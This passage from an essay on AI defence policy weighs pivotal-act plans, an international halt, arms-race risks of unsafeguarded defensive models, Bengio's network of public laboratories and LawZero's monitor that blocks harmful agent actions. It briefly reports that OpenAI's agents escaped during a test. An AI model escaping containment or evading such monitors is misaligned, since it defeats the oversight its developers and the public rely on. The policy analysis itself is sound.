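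I find Critch's objections persuasive as a reason for companies not to make such plans, but they don't show that ordinary defence will be enough. That depends on whether a single failure would be fatal. The world could learn from the attack on Hugging Face, and as long as failures are like that one, defenders can improve with practice and don't need to stop every attempt. But they might not get a second chance against a superhuman AI or an engineered pandemic.

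Yudkowsky's plan also needs an AI that is powerful enough to carry out the act and reliably obedient, and he doubts that anyone knows how to build one. In 2025 he and Nate Soares called instead for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. One reply to Dickson also urged governments to shut down all frontier AI development immediately. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he found it hard to imagine a stable world with increasingly capable systems that have both civilian and military uses, according to openparliament.ca. A halt would avoid one company attacking the others, but as with any other global agreement, violations would be hard to detect and the terms hard to enforce.

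### Whether defence feeds the race

Defenders have good reasons to want models without safeguards. Refusals get in the way of their work, and running such a model lets them learn what an attacker's model will do. But a model that can find every way into a power station is dangerous whoever owns it. Someone could steal it, or it could escape during a test, as OpenAI's agents did.

Suppose a country has a 10% chance of a serious attack each year. One well-guarded model without safeguards would help its defenders cut that to 6%, but would add a 1% chance of a serious accident or theft, so the total risk would fall to about 7%. Suppose instead that five agencies each insist on having their own model, and the four extra models find little that the first one missed. The total risk would then be almost 11%, which is higher than the 10% risk with no such model.

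Rivals may also misread the purpose of a defensive model. If one state trains a model to find flaws in its own networks, its neighbour knows that the model could find flaws in other networks too, and so has a reason to build one itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note, that this kind of mutual fear is worse when attack is easier than defence. Other scholars dispute that an advantage for attackers always makes the world less stable.

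*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. When defence is much easier, states can deter attacks with few weapons. When attack is much easier, wars are likely but tend to be quick and small. In between, states have to arm heavily to deter one another, and any wars are large. If that carried over to AI, a modest improvement in defence could make things worse before a larger one made them better. But the model covers only two states choosing how heavily to arm, not a criminal whom nobody can deter or a pandemic that spreads to every country.

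Some defensive AI avoids this problem. A model that recognises fraudulent payments, unusual voltages in a power grid or dangerous DNA orders doesn't need to be able to attack anything. Nouri wants the US government to pay for specialised models like these and make them easy enough for small utilities and schools to use. Rivals would have little reason to fear them. Models that search for unknown flaws are the difficult case, because they need much the same skills as an attacker.

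### Bengio's network of public laboratories

If defenders need a few very dangerous models, someone must decide who may hold them. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries. Under democratic oversight, they would study AI safety and prepare defences against rogue AI, including defensive AI systems. With nothing to sell, they would have less reason to neglect safety. Having several laboratories would also make it less likely that one government or one mistake could ruin the whole effort.

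But the more laboratories hold the weights, the more places there are to steal them from. The network could reduce this risk by keeping the strongest model at one or two sites and having the other laboratories check the work done there, but that would give the host governments more power over the model. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 against combining Western efforts to build human-level AI into a single project, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. That objection applies less to a network, but only if its members can really refuse one another.

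Money and speed are more immediate problems. The laboratories would need models close to the best commercial ones, or they would be preparing for outdated attacks. At the prices assumed earlier, the final training run for a leading model can cost $700 million. Several governments would have to agree on a budget every year, while companies released new models every few months. The network could instead borrow models from the companies, as government testers do now, but then it would lose its intended independence from them. Countries left out might also see the network as a military alliance and build their own network.

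Bengio has started with a smaller project at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 with about $30 million in initial funding. LawZero is working on an AI that would estimate whether another system's proposed action is likely to cause harm, without pursuing goals of its own. Such an AI could block dangerous actions by agents whose operators install it. Criminals would not install it, so defenders would still need other ways to stop their agents.
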